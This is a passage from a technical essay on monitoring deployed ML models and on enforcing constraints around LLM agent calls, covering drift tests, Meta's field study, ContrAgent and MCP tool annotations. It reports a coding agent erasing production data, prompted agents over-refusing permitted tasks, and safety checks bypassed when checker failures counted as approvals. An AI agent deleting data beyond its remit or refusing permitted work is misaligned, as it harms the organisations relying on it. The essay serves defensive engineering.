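F₁(z) is the share of reference values at or below z, and F₂(z) is the same share for recent values. If 90% of last month's temperatures were at or below 38.0 but only 80% of today's are, D is at least 10 percentage points. At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold that it would exceed by chance alone 5% of the time. For samples of n and m values, the threshold is roughly 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)).

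The threshold shrinks as the samples grow. The last column below assumes that temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees.

| Readings in each sample | Gap that raises an alarm | Equivalent change in the average temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 percentage points | 0.24 °C |
| 1,000 | 6 percentage points | 0.08 °C |
| 100,000 | 0.6 percentage points | 0.008 °C |

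With 100,000 readings on each side, the test can detect a change of less than a hundredth of a degree. A change that small moves any patient's fever score by at most 0.004, so the alarm would be statistically correct but useless to a nurse.

The same test can miss a serious fault that affects few readings. If one of the hospital's 50 thermometers starts to read a degree low, the gap in the pooled data is only about 1.4 points, which a test with 1,000 readings on each side would usually miss. Testing each thermometer separately works much better. The gap in the faulty thermometer's readings is about 68 points, so 100 readings on each side of the change are plenty.

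When a team tests each feature separately, false alarms accumulate. If it tests 50 independent features every day at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it gets an average of 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day, and at least one on 92% of days (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). When the features are correlated, the average is still 2.5, but the alarms tend to cluster. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the team tests each feature at the 0.1% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to 5% or less. With 1,000 readings on each side, it also raises the gap needed for an alarm from about 6 points to about 9.

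Images are harder to test, because a single pixel means little. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of condensing images before testing them. They altered two standard image collections, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class. The best method overall was to run the images through the classifier and apply a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, with the Bonferroni correction, to each of its output scores. This detected 19% of the changes from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. Large changes were detectable more than half the time from 20 images, while small ones needed 10,000.

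Condensing the data also discards information. Many different images can produce the same scores, so in principle the inputs could change completely while the scores stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues consider this unlikely unless someone arranges it deliberately.

### Changed units and changed meanings

A change of unit is usually easy to catch because it moves every value at once. Body temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit don't overlap, so D is 1, its largest possible value. Four readings of each kind are enough for an alarm at the 5% level, since only 2 of the 70 ways to split eight values into two groups of four would separate them completely by chance.

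Values can change meaning without changing their distribution. Suppose a software fault shuffles the temperatures among the patients on a ward where one in ten has a fever. About nine in ten of the feverish patients now have someone else's normal reading. But the ward's list of temperatures is the same as before, so D is 0, every value is within range, and the model reports the usual number of fevers.

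Checking the correlations between columns might help. Fever tends to raise the heart rate, so shuffling the temperatures alone would weaken the correlation between temperature and heart rate. If the fault moved each patient's whole record to another patient, this correlation would remain too, and nothing in the inputs would be unusual. The hospital could discover the fault only from information outside the records, such as a scan of the patient's wristband, or from which patients turned out to be ill.

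In standard notation, X is a model's inputs and Y is the true outcome. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, call a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, feature drift. A change in P(Y | X), the chance of each outcome for a given input, is concept drift. Moving whole records changes only P(Y | X), and a test that uses only X cannot detect that change, however much data it has.

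### Two months of monitoring at Meta

Most evidence about these checks comes from faults that researchers created. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) instead reports a field study of real faults at Meta, in two pipelines that predict whether users will click on recommended media. Each pipeline had at least 20,000 features, and engineers frequently retrained the models on new data.

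The pipelines already had schema checks, but corrupted data still got through. Engineers had to write the rules for each feature by hand, and the rules became too hard to maintain as the data changed and people left. They had also abandoned an earlier monitoring tool because someone had to keep adjusting its alarm thresholds.

The researchers took about a month of data from each pipeline in summer 2022 and treated each day as one batch. They and the on-call engineers defined a failure as a day when the model's error rose too far above its recent average, its predicted probabilities were too far off, or the number of clicks fell sharply. Depending on how strict the limits were, 17% to 33% of days were failures in the first pipeline and 44% to 59% in the second.

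The GATE method computes summary statistics for every feature each day and groups features that usually move together. It then compares the day with the most similar earlier days. This avoids two common kinds of false alarm. Comparing similar days keeps a weekend from triggering an alarm just because it differs from Friday, and grouping features means that a hundred related features that change together count as one change.

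To compare methods, the researchers set each one's threshold to catch 90% of the failures, then measured precision, the share of alarms that were correct. GATE's precision was on average 2.9 times that of an existing method in the first pipeline and 1.3 times in the second. The older method did slightly better in the second pipeline on a measure that averages over all thresholds, but an alarm every day in that pipeline would already have been correct about half the time.

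Both pipelines were important and in real use, but they had few failures. Seventeen per cent of 30 days is five days, and catching 90% of five failures means catching all five, so the precision depends heavily on whichever failure is hardest to detect. A drop in clicks also counted as a failure, even if the data was sound and the model worked properly.

The grouping also helped engineers. In one case, a model's performance had fallen and nobody had found the cause for several days. Most of its more than 10,000 features had at least one unusual statistic, so a list of unusual features did not help. The most unusual group contained many features related to audio, which pointed to a bug in the app's sound.

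### Testing for shifts that harm accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that a two-sample test detects a difference between the training and test sets of even MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The difference was far too large to be due to chance, but it did not reduce accuracy. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. The test correctly detected a change, but the classifier worked as well as before.

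A team mainly wants to know whether the model is making more mistakes, which normally requires labels, meaning the true outcomes. These may arrive late, as when a bank learns only months later whether a borrower has defaulted. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having a person label only the inputs that look most typical of the new data and checking the model on those. They got a good approximation of the accuracy by labeling between a thousandth and a hundredth of the inputs.

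Some newer tests use no labels at all. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, rely on disagreement between slightly different versions of a model. Their method, D3M, works in three steps:

1. During training, it learns a range of plausible settings for the network's last layer instead of a single one.
2. Before deployment, it draws many versions from this range and records how far the most dissenting version departs from the main model on batches of familiar data.
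3. In use, it repeats the measurement on new batches and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in 90% of the familiar ones.

The researchers tested it on three datasets where the model was known to get worse. By design, about 10% of batches from unchanged data would cause a false alarm.

| New data | Detected from 10 inputs | From 20 | From 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
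| A second collection of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph-node slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart results varied widely with the random seed, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness. The drop from 38% to 25% with more data probably reflects the same noise. An older method, Detectron, did better on heart patients and photographs with 50 inputs, but it needs further training each time it runs. It also needs the original training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep.

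On hospital admissions, D3M mostly distinguished harmless changes from harmful ones. A model that predicted deaths from data before 2018 stayed about as accurate in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with progressively more older patients, its accuracy clearly fell, and both D3M and the other methods detected the drop.

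Disagreement is a useful signal only if the versions disagree where the model is wrong. The versions of the fever model would all agree on the Fahrenheit readings. One might place the boundary for fever at 37.9 degrees and another at 38.1, but at 98.6 they would all report a fever with complete confidence. A range check takes almost no compute and catches this failure immediately, so comparing versions can't replace it.

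Adding a few labels gives stronger guarantees. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model guess the missing labels and use a few true ones to correct for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

error rate = U + (T − G)

U is the monitored model's error rate on unlabelled inputs, judged by the guessed labels. On the inputs with true labels, T is its error rate judged by those labels and G is its error rate judged by the guesses. If U is 12%, T is 18% and G is 13%, the guesses understate the error rate on the labelled inputs by 5 points, and adding those points to U gives a corrected estimate of 17%.

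The monitor raises an alarm when a statistical test indicates that the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance. In the main experiments, the chance of a false alarm was at most 25%, however long the monitor ran. Ordinary daily tests have no such limit. Testing one feature at the 5% level every day for 50 days gives a 92% chance of at least one false alarm, the same as testing 50 features in one day.

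At each step, the monitor received one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones, for which it used guessed labels. When the researchers gradually added noise to images, the average error passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for a method that used only the labelled inputs. A method without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. With a language model that answered questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, and the method that used only labelled inputs did so at about 530. The guessed labels shortened the delay in both cases, but most of it remained.

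Part of the delay occurs because the monitor measures the model's average error over all steps so far. If a model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 steps and then 20%, its average error doesn't reach 15% until step 2,000. The longer a model has worked well, the longer a sudden failure can take to show in the average. The guarantee allows any kind of shift, but it requires the labelled inputs to be a random sample of what the model receives. If a hospital confirms the diagnosis only for patients who seem ill, the labels will not represent the other patients.

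You also can't tell from a drop in accuracy what caused it, and an estimate made without labels can be badly wrong if it assumes the wrong cause. Leest and colleagues show this with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Suppose the records show that customers are listening less. They may really be losing interest, or a fault in combining two tables may have replaced their activity with zeros. The researchers simulated both cases and tried two existing ways of estimating the model's F1 score. Reweighting gives more weight to past customers who resemble the present ones, so it assumes that the customers changed. Label transfer matches present records to past ones and copies the outcomes, so it assumes that only the recording changed.

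| What changed | Error if the old score is simply reused | Error with reweighting | Error with label transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Tables failed to combine | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but did worse than making no estimate when it was false. The researchers' own method uses logs from the data pipeline, such as a note of which records failed to combine, to reproduce the fault in old data with known outcomes. It then reweights that data to match the current customers. With missing values in the cancellation data, the average error in F1 was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for reweighting alone.

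In a simulated twelve-week deployment, the method still missed a sharp fall in accuracy in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The researchers did not establish why. The labels that would have revealed the fall arrived 37 days late.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews other recent tests for harmful shifts. One, by Prinster and colleagues (2025), adapts to mild changes and is meant to identify whether a harmful one comes from extreme inputs or concept drift. The review's main criticism is that such tests detect harmful shifts but include no procedure for responding to them.

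### Detecting a single unfamiliar input

The statistical tests above all need a batch of data, but a car or a hospital may have to decide about a single input immediately. An input unlike the training data is usually called "out of distribution". *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) sets a simple standard for detecting such inputs, which is to distrust the model when its highest class probability is low. This probability tends to be higher for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified or out-of-distribution ones. But a model can also assign a high probability to an unfamiliar input, and the fever model's certainty about a Fahrenheit reading is an extreme example.

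Later methods often measure how far a new input's features inside the network lie from those of the training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that both this approach and checking the model's confidence have errors that no adjustment can remove. They test whether an input produces unusual features or an unconfident answer, not whether it came from an unfamiliar source. The National Academies warn that a new kind of object can still produce ordinary features. The best way to measure distance also depends on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, which nobody knows in advance.

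Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should reject inputs the model gets wrong, whether or not they are familiar. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs might not make a system much safer, because a model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and makes mistakes on familiar ones. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a classifier usually gets some of its own training examples wrong.

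An invented set of 10,000 inputs shows how much this can matter:

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 9,310 | 490 |
| Unfamiliar input | 120 | 80 |

A detector that flags all 200 unfamiliar inputs and nothing else would score perfectly on a test of detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it would catch only 80 of the model's 570 mistakes (14%) and reject 120 correct answers. In experiments on popular datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that excellent results on unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those results doesn't identify the one that detects mistakes best.

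There is still a case for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the example, the model is wrong on 40% of unfamiliar inputs and only 5% of familiar ones. A developer can estimate the 5% from held-out data before deployment, but can't estimate the 40% until unfamiliar inputs arrive and someone labels them. A monitor trained to predict mistakes has a similar limitation, because its developers can train it only on mistakes they have already collected. It makes sense to judge a monitor by the mistakes it catches, as Guérin and colleagues propose, and to report its results on unfamiliar inputs separately.

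### Monitoring operating conditions and comparing sensors

A system can also check its surroundings rather than the model's input. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system designed only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can establish whether the car is on a freeway, and a camera can measure the light and detect fog or rain. If the software that recognises fog is also learned, it will sometimes miss fog, and the system will then operate in conditions it was not designed for. NHTSA is investigating a possible failure of this kind in Tesla's cameras.

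Such a monitor works best when it doesn't rely on the component it protects. For example, it can use a clock and an almanac to determine that it is night even if the camera is faulty. Inputs can still be unfamiliar within the operating conditions, such as when a new type of vehicle appears on a sunny freeway, so the National Academies want systems in open environments to detect novelty as well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring at several levels, including the sensor data, the surroundings, the flow of data between parts, and the model's response time and outputs.

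Comparing two sensors can expose a fault that leaves every individual reading plausible. Suppose a nurse takes each temperature with two thermometers, each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.14 degrees. If an alarm goes off whenever the readings differ by more than 0.5 degrees, it would give a false alarm about four times in 10,000 measurements while both thermometers work. If one probe wears and reads a degree low, nearly every measurement would set off the alarm. The nurse would know something was wrong, but would need a third thermometer to find out which probe to replace.

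This assumes that the two thermometers fail independently. Two probes from the same batch may wear at the same rate and give the same wrong temperature, just as both of Ariane 5's guidance units overflowed. Instruments that work differently are less likely to share a fault, but their readings also differ more when nothing is wrong. If one thermometer measures the skin and the other the ear, the normal difference between them, after correction for the average gap, might have a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees. To keep the same false-alarm rate, the hospital would have to raise the limit to 1.4 degrees, and a probe that reads a degree low would then trigger an alarm only about 16% of the time. Averaging the difference over 25 patients would reduce its standard deviation to 0.08 degrees, if the variation is independent between patients. This would make the worn probe obvious, but only after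 25 patients had received a wrong reading.

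## How to enforce assumptions around model calls and tool calls

A nurse may question a wrong score from the fever model, but in an agent, ordinary code often acts on a language model's reply before anyone reads it. That code may assume, for example, that the reply names a tool the agent has. The model can't guarantee this, because its behaviour varies from run to run and text in its input can change that behaviour. Engineers can enforce such assumptions where the program calls the model and where the agent calls a tool. They can also write some of them into the tool's description.

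### What programs check today

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including coding agents, web-browsing agents and personal assistants. A call site is a place in a program's code that sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. The researchers sorted the constraints at each site into three phases:

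- **Before the call**, constraints limit when the program calls the model and with what input.
- **In the prompt**, they shape the request, for example by asking for one of three labels.
- **After the reply**, they determine which replies the program accepts.

They also recorded how strongly the program enforces each constraint. The PocketOS deletion, in which a coding agent erased a company's production data, shows the difference between the three strengths:

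| Strength | How it could have protected the data | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked of the model | The prompt tells the agent not to delete storage | A mistake by the model, or text that persuades it otherwise |
| Checked in code | The program rejects every deletion request | A bug in the check |
| Impossible by design | The agent's access token does not permit deletions | A mistake about what the token permits |

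Weng and colleagues hold that a constraint does not fail if the model lacks the means to break it. But people can wrongly believe that the model lacks the means, as they did at PocketOS and in the exercises where Claude models reached real companies.

### Working out what a call site should check

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so the researchers needed a standard that did not come from the code. They used four AI agents, each with access to different information:

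1. One agent read the call site and described what this step of the program must achieve. Every statement had to remain true if a developer replaced the current prompt, parser and checks.
2. Another agent saw only this description. It listed ways the step could fail and proposed constraints to prevent them. It kept a constraint only if it could give an example of a failure that would happen without it, if the constraint rejected no legitimate reply, and if no other constraint already covered it.
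3. A third agent saw only the code and listed the constraints that the program enforces.
4. The last agent compared the two lists and marked each expected constraint as satisfied or not.

Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work and made 17,428 judgments. The first step is the weakest, because an agent that reads the code may omit from its description whatever the code omits. Reviewers who could not see the code flagged 48 descriptions as too close to the implementation. Excluding these changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. The expected contracts still depend on judgment, and other analysts might have included slightly different constraints.

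### Many checks, few complete contracts

Of the models' outputs, 48% could run as code or determine what the program did next. In 73% of these cases, no person saw the output before it took effect.

Most call sites (82%) had checks in code both before and after the call, but 63% of the expected constraints were unmet, and only 5.3% of sites satisfied their whole contract. The most common problem was a check that covered only some values, conditions or paths through the program.

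The 5.3% figure mostly follows from the 63% figure. A site with five constraints and an independent 37% chance of meeting each would meet all five only 0.7% of the time (0.37⁵). The median site satisfied a third of its contract, which is a better description of ordinary practice.

Checks on the reply looked more thorough than they were, and this gap was larger than for other checks. Programs enforced 97% of their existing after-reply constraints in code, but 72% of the expected constraints were unmet. Much of this code keeps the program running by extracting the usable part of a reply or retrying after an error, but it seldom tests whether the content is acceptable. Code for extracting and tidying text appeared 557 times, while checks that a value is in an allowed set or range appeared 114 times.

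Developers also relied on the model to follow 268 constraints on form that code could easily have checked but didn't. In one trading system, the prompt limits the reply to eight market indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. Riskier outputs were not protected much better than others. Sites whose output could steer the program lacked 61% of their expected constraints, compared with 66% for other sites.

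### The STORM topic gate

STORM, a research system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, first asks a language model whether the user's topic is appropriate. It tells the model to answer either "Yes." or "No" with a reason. STORM rejects the topic if the reply begins with "No" and approves it after any other reply.

The code assumes that every objection will start with "No", and only the prompt supports that assumption. A reply of "no" in lower case therefore counts as approval. So does "I can't help with this topic", although a model that refuses to discuss a topic probably doesn't consider it appropriate.

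STORM handles errors more safely than refusals. If this step raises an error, the program rejects the topic. A refusal by the model raises no error, so the topic passes.

Reversing the test would fix this. If the code approved a topic only when the model replied exactly "Yes.", a refusal would block the topic. The program would also reject some acceptable topics, for example when the model answers "Yes, that's fine", but users would soon report these mistakes to the developer.

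### Common gaps

Weng and colleagues sorted 99% of the unmet constraints into ten patterns. The invented examples below all involve an agent that handles refunds for a shop.

| Pattern | Unmet constraints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input | 330 | The program asks for a decision although the order record is blank |
| Unchecked content | 253 | The reply cites an order that the customer never mentioned |
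| Partial format check | 249 | The code checks that there is an amount, but not that it is a number |
| Vague prompt | 242 | The prompt doesn't mention the refund limit |
| Failure treated as success | 146 | The approval check times out, and the program issues the refund |
| Unchecked action | 138 | The model names a tool it was not offered, and the program runs it |
| Check on some paths only | 101 | The limit applies to card refunds but not to bank transfers |
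| Badly assembled request | 93 | The program pastes in a customer's email without marking where it ends |
| Too much authority | 90 | A model that only needs to look up orders can also delete them |
| Limit stated only in the prompt | 43 | The prompt gives the limit, but no code compares the amount with it |

Without a check, a language model can call tools it wasn't offered, even when no attacker is involved. In JARVIS, a system that picks AI models to carry out a user's task, the language model chose a tool outside the list of candidates in all five test runs. It had invented the names, which happened to exist in the full catalogue.

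Treating a failure as success can also disable other protections. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check in which a model judges whether a tool call complies with a security policy. In the version studied, the program allowed the call if the model's answer was empty or unreadable, or if the request failed. Two later safeguards would have blocked the call if the checker had crashed, but they never took effect because the program had already turned the failure into an ordinary approval.

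Most gaps would not let an agent do something unauthorised. The researchers traced each of the 1,697 gaps by hand and found 114 (7%) where the missing constraint was part of a path to real harm. These came from 60 underlying faults, of which 38 caused the harmful behaviour in tests. Code changes of 1 to 366 lines stopped the original attack or error in all 38 cases and fixed 23 of the faults completely. The other 15 were only partly fixed, often because a complete fix would have required the code to judge what a text meant.

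The 7% figure covers only security gaps. It excludes gaps whose only effect was a failed run or a poorer result, so a research agent that writes a wrong summary without reporting an error would not count. Some of the 22 faults that did not appear in tests may also appear later. In 15 of them, the model or the service running it declined to produce the harmful value, and another model might produce it.

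### A contract for the whole run

Checks at one call site can miss a mistake that involves several calls. For example, a shop's agent may be allowed to issue refunds and to ask for approval, but it breaks the shop's rules if it issues a refund before asking for approval. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a program that checks an agent's trace, the ordered record of its tool calls with their arguments and results.

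ContrAgent applies the assume-guarantee contract to agents. The assumptions cover what the environment supplies, such as tool results, users' messages and permissions. The guarantees cover what the agent does, including which tools it calls, in what order, how often and with what values. Engineers write both in a logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", or a language model drafts them for people to review.

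ContrAgent then turns each formula into an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and may change state after each event. The checking uses no language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict.

In the paper's main example, the contract requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits a refund to $42:

(no refund **until** approval) and **always** (if refund, then amount ≤ 42)

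An automaton for this formula needs three states: waiting for approval, approved, and broken. The table shows an invented run that includes the paper's example, a proposed refund of $50 after approval.

| Proposed action | State | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $30 | Waiting for approval | Block, because there is no approval yet |
| Obtain approval | Waiting for approval | Allow, and move to "approved" |
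| Refund $50 | Approved | Block, because the amount is above $42 |
| Refund $40 | Approved | Allow |
| Refund another $40 | Approved | Allow |

ContrAgent checks each call before the tool runs. If a call would move the automaton to "broken", ContrAgent blocks it, removes it from the trace and reports to the agent which contract the call would have violated. The run can then continue from the state before the call.

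In the last row, the customer has received $80 without any violation, because the contract limits each refund separately. ContrAgent can count calls, so a further rule could allow only one refund per order, but someone has to notice that the rule is missing.

### Which side failed

The refund contract has no real assumption, so only the agent can break it. Xiao and colleagues also describe a contract with an assumption that a policy service will supply valid authorisation information and a guarantee that the agent will keep refunds within the authorised limit. ContrAgent runs a separate automaton for each. If the service authorises $42 and the agent proposes $50, ContrAgent reports a violation of the guarantee, and an engineer should look at the agent. If the service's answer is invalid, ContrAgent reports a violation of the assumption, and the engineer should look at the service.

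ContrAgent can recognise an invalid answer only if someone has written a test for it. If the service returned $420 by mistake, in the right format, the assumption would appear to hold and the agent could issue a refund ten times too large. Wrong data returned with a success code is hard for any monitor of this kind to detect.

Some guarantees can't fail until the run is over. For example, if the agent must eventually send a confirmation after each refund, it can still do so at any time during the run. At the end, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any required action it hasn't taken, and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act.

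Contracts can also contradict each other. One might require the agent's next action after a complaint to be a refund, while another forbids refunds before approval. ContrAgent checks for such conflicts before the contracts go into use and reports the smallest sets of contracts that cannot all be satisfied.

### Results on customer-service procedures

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven areas, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Each task has a procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that were blocked. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks in each area.

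| Protection | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The prompt and the second model made the agent safer mainly by making it refuse too much. This problem got worse with longer procedures. The prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks when the procedure had one or two constraints, but only 18% when it had ten or more. ContrAgent's success rate was at least 77% at every length.

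When the researchers switched to a weaker model, safety fell from 94% to 45% with the procedure in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. ContrAgent's success rate still fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor that blocks wrong actions can't make a weak agent find the right ones.

The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. The researchers built the contracts from the same explicit procedures that the benchmark uses to decide what is forbidden, whereas a real company's policy may be vague or incomplete. When they replayed recorded runs from 23 models, the contracts detected only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs, and the researchers attribute the rest to rules that the contracts did not cover. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model, and newer ones probably follow a prompted procedure better. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point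 for ContrAgent.

### Facts that are missing from the trace

A monitor that reads only tool calls can't apply a rule that depends on information missing from those calls. Suppose a shop gives refunds only within 30 days of purchase. If the agent never looks up the purchase date, the trace shows a $40 refund but not whether it was allowed. For another benchmark of customer-service conversations, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that ContrAgent could check from the names, arguments and order of the calls. They left out rules that needed facts from the company's database.

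That benchmark also shows why a count of violations needs interpretation. Claude 3.7 reached the right final result in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the area of business, but it always broke a rule in at least one of the four. In nearly every successful run, it broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without this rule, the share of tasks with four correct and rule-abiding attempts rose from zero to 59% for a shop, 26% for an airline and 19% for a telecoms company.

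ContrAgent also misses harm in the text itself, such as a false promise to a customer. It assumes that the software running the agent reports every event accurately. If a tool call bypasses that software, the automaton never receives it.

### Other rule languages for agents

A simpler kind of rule responds to one event. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For a bank transfer, the trigger is the agent's attempt to send money, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. This rule would stop an agent from paying someone outside the family who has the same name as a relative, as long as the program has a correct list of relatives.

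AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code. Its rules are easy to read, and a team could start with a few. Xiao and colleagues object mainly that such rules don't separate what the environment must do from what the agent must do, so a team can't tell from a violation whether the environment or the agent failed.

Writing the rules takes effort, and language models can do only part of it. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. Newer models may do better, but a missing rule is still harder for a reviewer to spot than a wrong one.

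Later languages differ mainly in the information a rule can use. In *Sapien* (2026), rules describe permitted sequences of tool calls and can carry a value from one call to the next, for example to check that the agent refunds the same order it looked up. If a condition is too vague to code, such as "the message is polite", a rule can use a language model to check it. This covers more policies, but the verdict then depends on another learned component.

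*LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each proposed call against a trusted copy of the company's data as well as the history of earlier events, so it could apply the 30-day refund rule. It does not accept text in a tool's output as evidence. The copy of the data has to be up to date, which is another assumption to monitor.

In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a language model for an in-car assistant translates a written policy into rules at the start of a conversation, and ordinary code applies them to live data. One policy requires the car to close any window that is more than 20% open when the air conditioning comes on. If the windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the code determines that the first two must close. If the model mistranslated 20% as 80%, the code would reliably apply the wrong rule.

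Teams can also enforce rules at the operating-system level. With *ActPlane* (2026), a team can prevent a coding agent from committing code until its tests have passed. An agent can write a script that performs many operations and run it with a single tool call, so a monitor of tool calls may detect only that one command. The operating system, however, handles each file and program the script uses.

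These systems are hard to compare fairly, partly because of the available benchmarks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rules about an agent's history depend on provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from. A benchmark without this record can't show whether such rules work.

### What a tool can declare about itself

All these checks depend on knowing what a tool does. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A wrong tool description can do more damage as agents increasingly use tools to change outside systems, not only to look things up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis in which tools that make such changes grew from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

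The current version of the standard dates from 28 July 2026. In November, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, were still organising work on the next one. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the July version, lets a tool declare:

- a name and a description in ordinary language
- an input schema for its arguments
- an optional output schema for its results
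- optional annotations about its behaviour

The schemas are the part that software can check. The server that provides a tool must validate all inputs, and its results must match its output schema if it declares one. The client, the agent's side of the connection, should check the results too, but the standard doesn't require it.

The standard's example is a weather tool whose output schema defines the temperature as a number. The unit appears only in the field's description, "Temperature in celsius". A schema check doesn't interpret descriptions, so a switch to Fahrenheit would go unnoticed, as it did with the fever model. Limiting the number to between −90 and 60 would catch a reading of 72 °F but not one of 50 °F.

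The July version of MCP lets developers put more into a schema. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), it allows every keyword in the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, the format MCP uses. These include conditions, so a payment tool could require an order number whenever the payment is a refund. But a schema describes the form of a single request or result. It can't express that an approval must come before the refund, or that the order number must belong to the customer.

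The annotations cover behaviour, but they are only hints. A client assumes the cautious answer when a tool declares nothing:

| Hint | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| Destructive | Might it delete or overwrite something? | Yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

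The protocol does not verify these answers. A tool labeled read-only can still delete files, so clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A March post by Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which enforces one. The post recommends using access controls or a sandbox when safety would otherwise depend on an annotation being true. It also reports that many servers provide no annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

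A tool description that is wrong by mistake can have the same effect as a deliberately false one. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose descriptions don't match their code. It recommends that developers describe only functions that exist and disclose any changes a tool makes, and that clients check that a tool's description matches its code before offering it to a model.

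Asking a person to confirm dangerous calls helps only if that person sees the question. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) classifies MCP servers and includes a category for tools that ask for confirmation but go ahead anyway if the client can't display the question. Gemini CLI's policy check had the same flaw.

Even honest and complete annotations would leave out much of what an agent needs to know. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools on servers in the official MCP registry (*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 2026). Many had annotations, but the standard hints could not fully express any of the properties they considered necessary for safe work across several calls. These properties include whether the agent can undo an action and whether it can find out if an unanswered request took effect.

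In one of their examples, an agent has a budget of €1,500 for a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but their total of €1,600 exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and tries to cancel the flight, but the ticket is non-refundable. The airline could have mentioned this in the tool's description, though MCP has no standard field for it. A contract with a running total, which ContrAgent supports, could have blocked whichever booking came second if the requests included the prices.

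## What to do when a check fails

When a check fails, some part of the system has to determine what happens next. ContrAgent, for example, blocks the tool call. Without a monitor like this, the language model has to detect the problem and choose a response itself.

### What agents do when a tool fails

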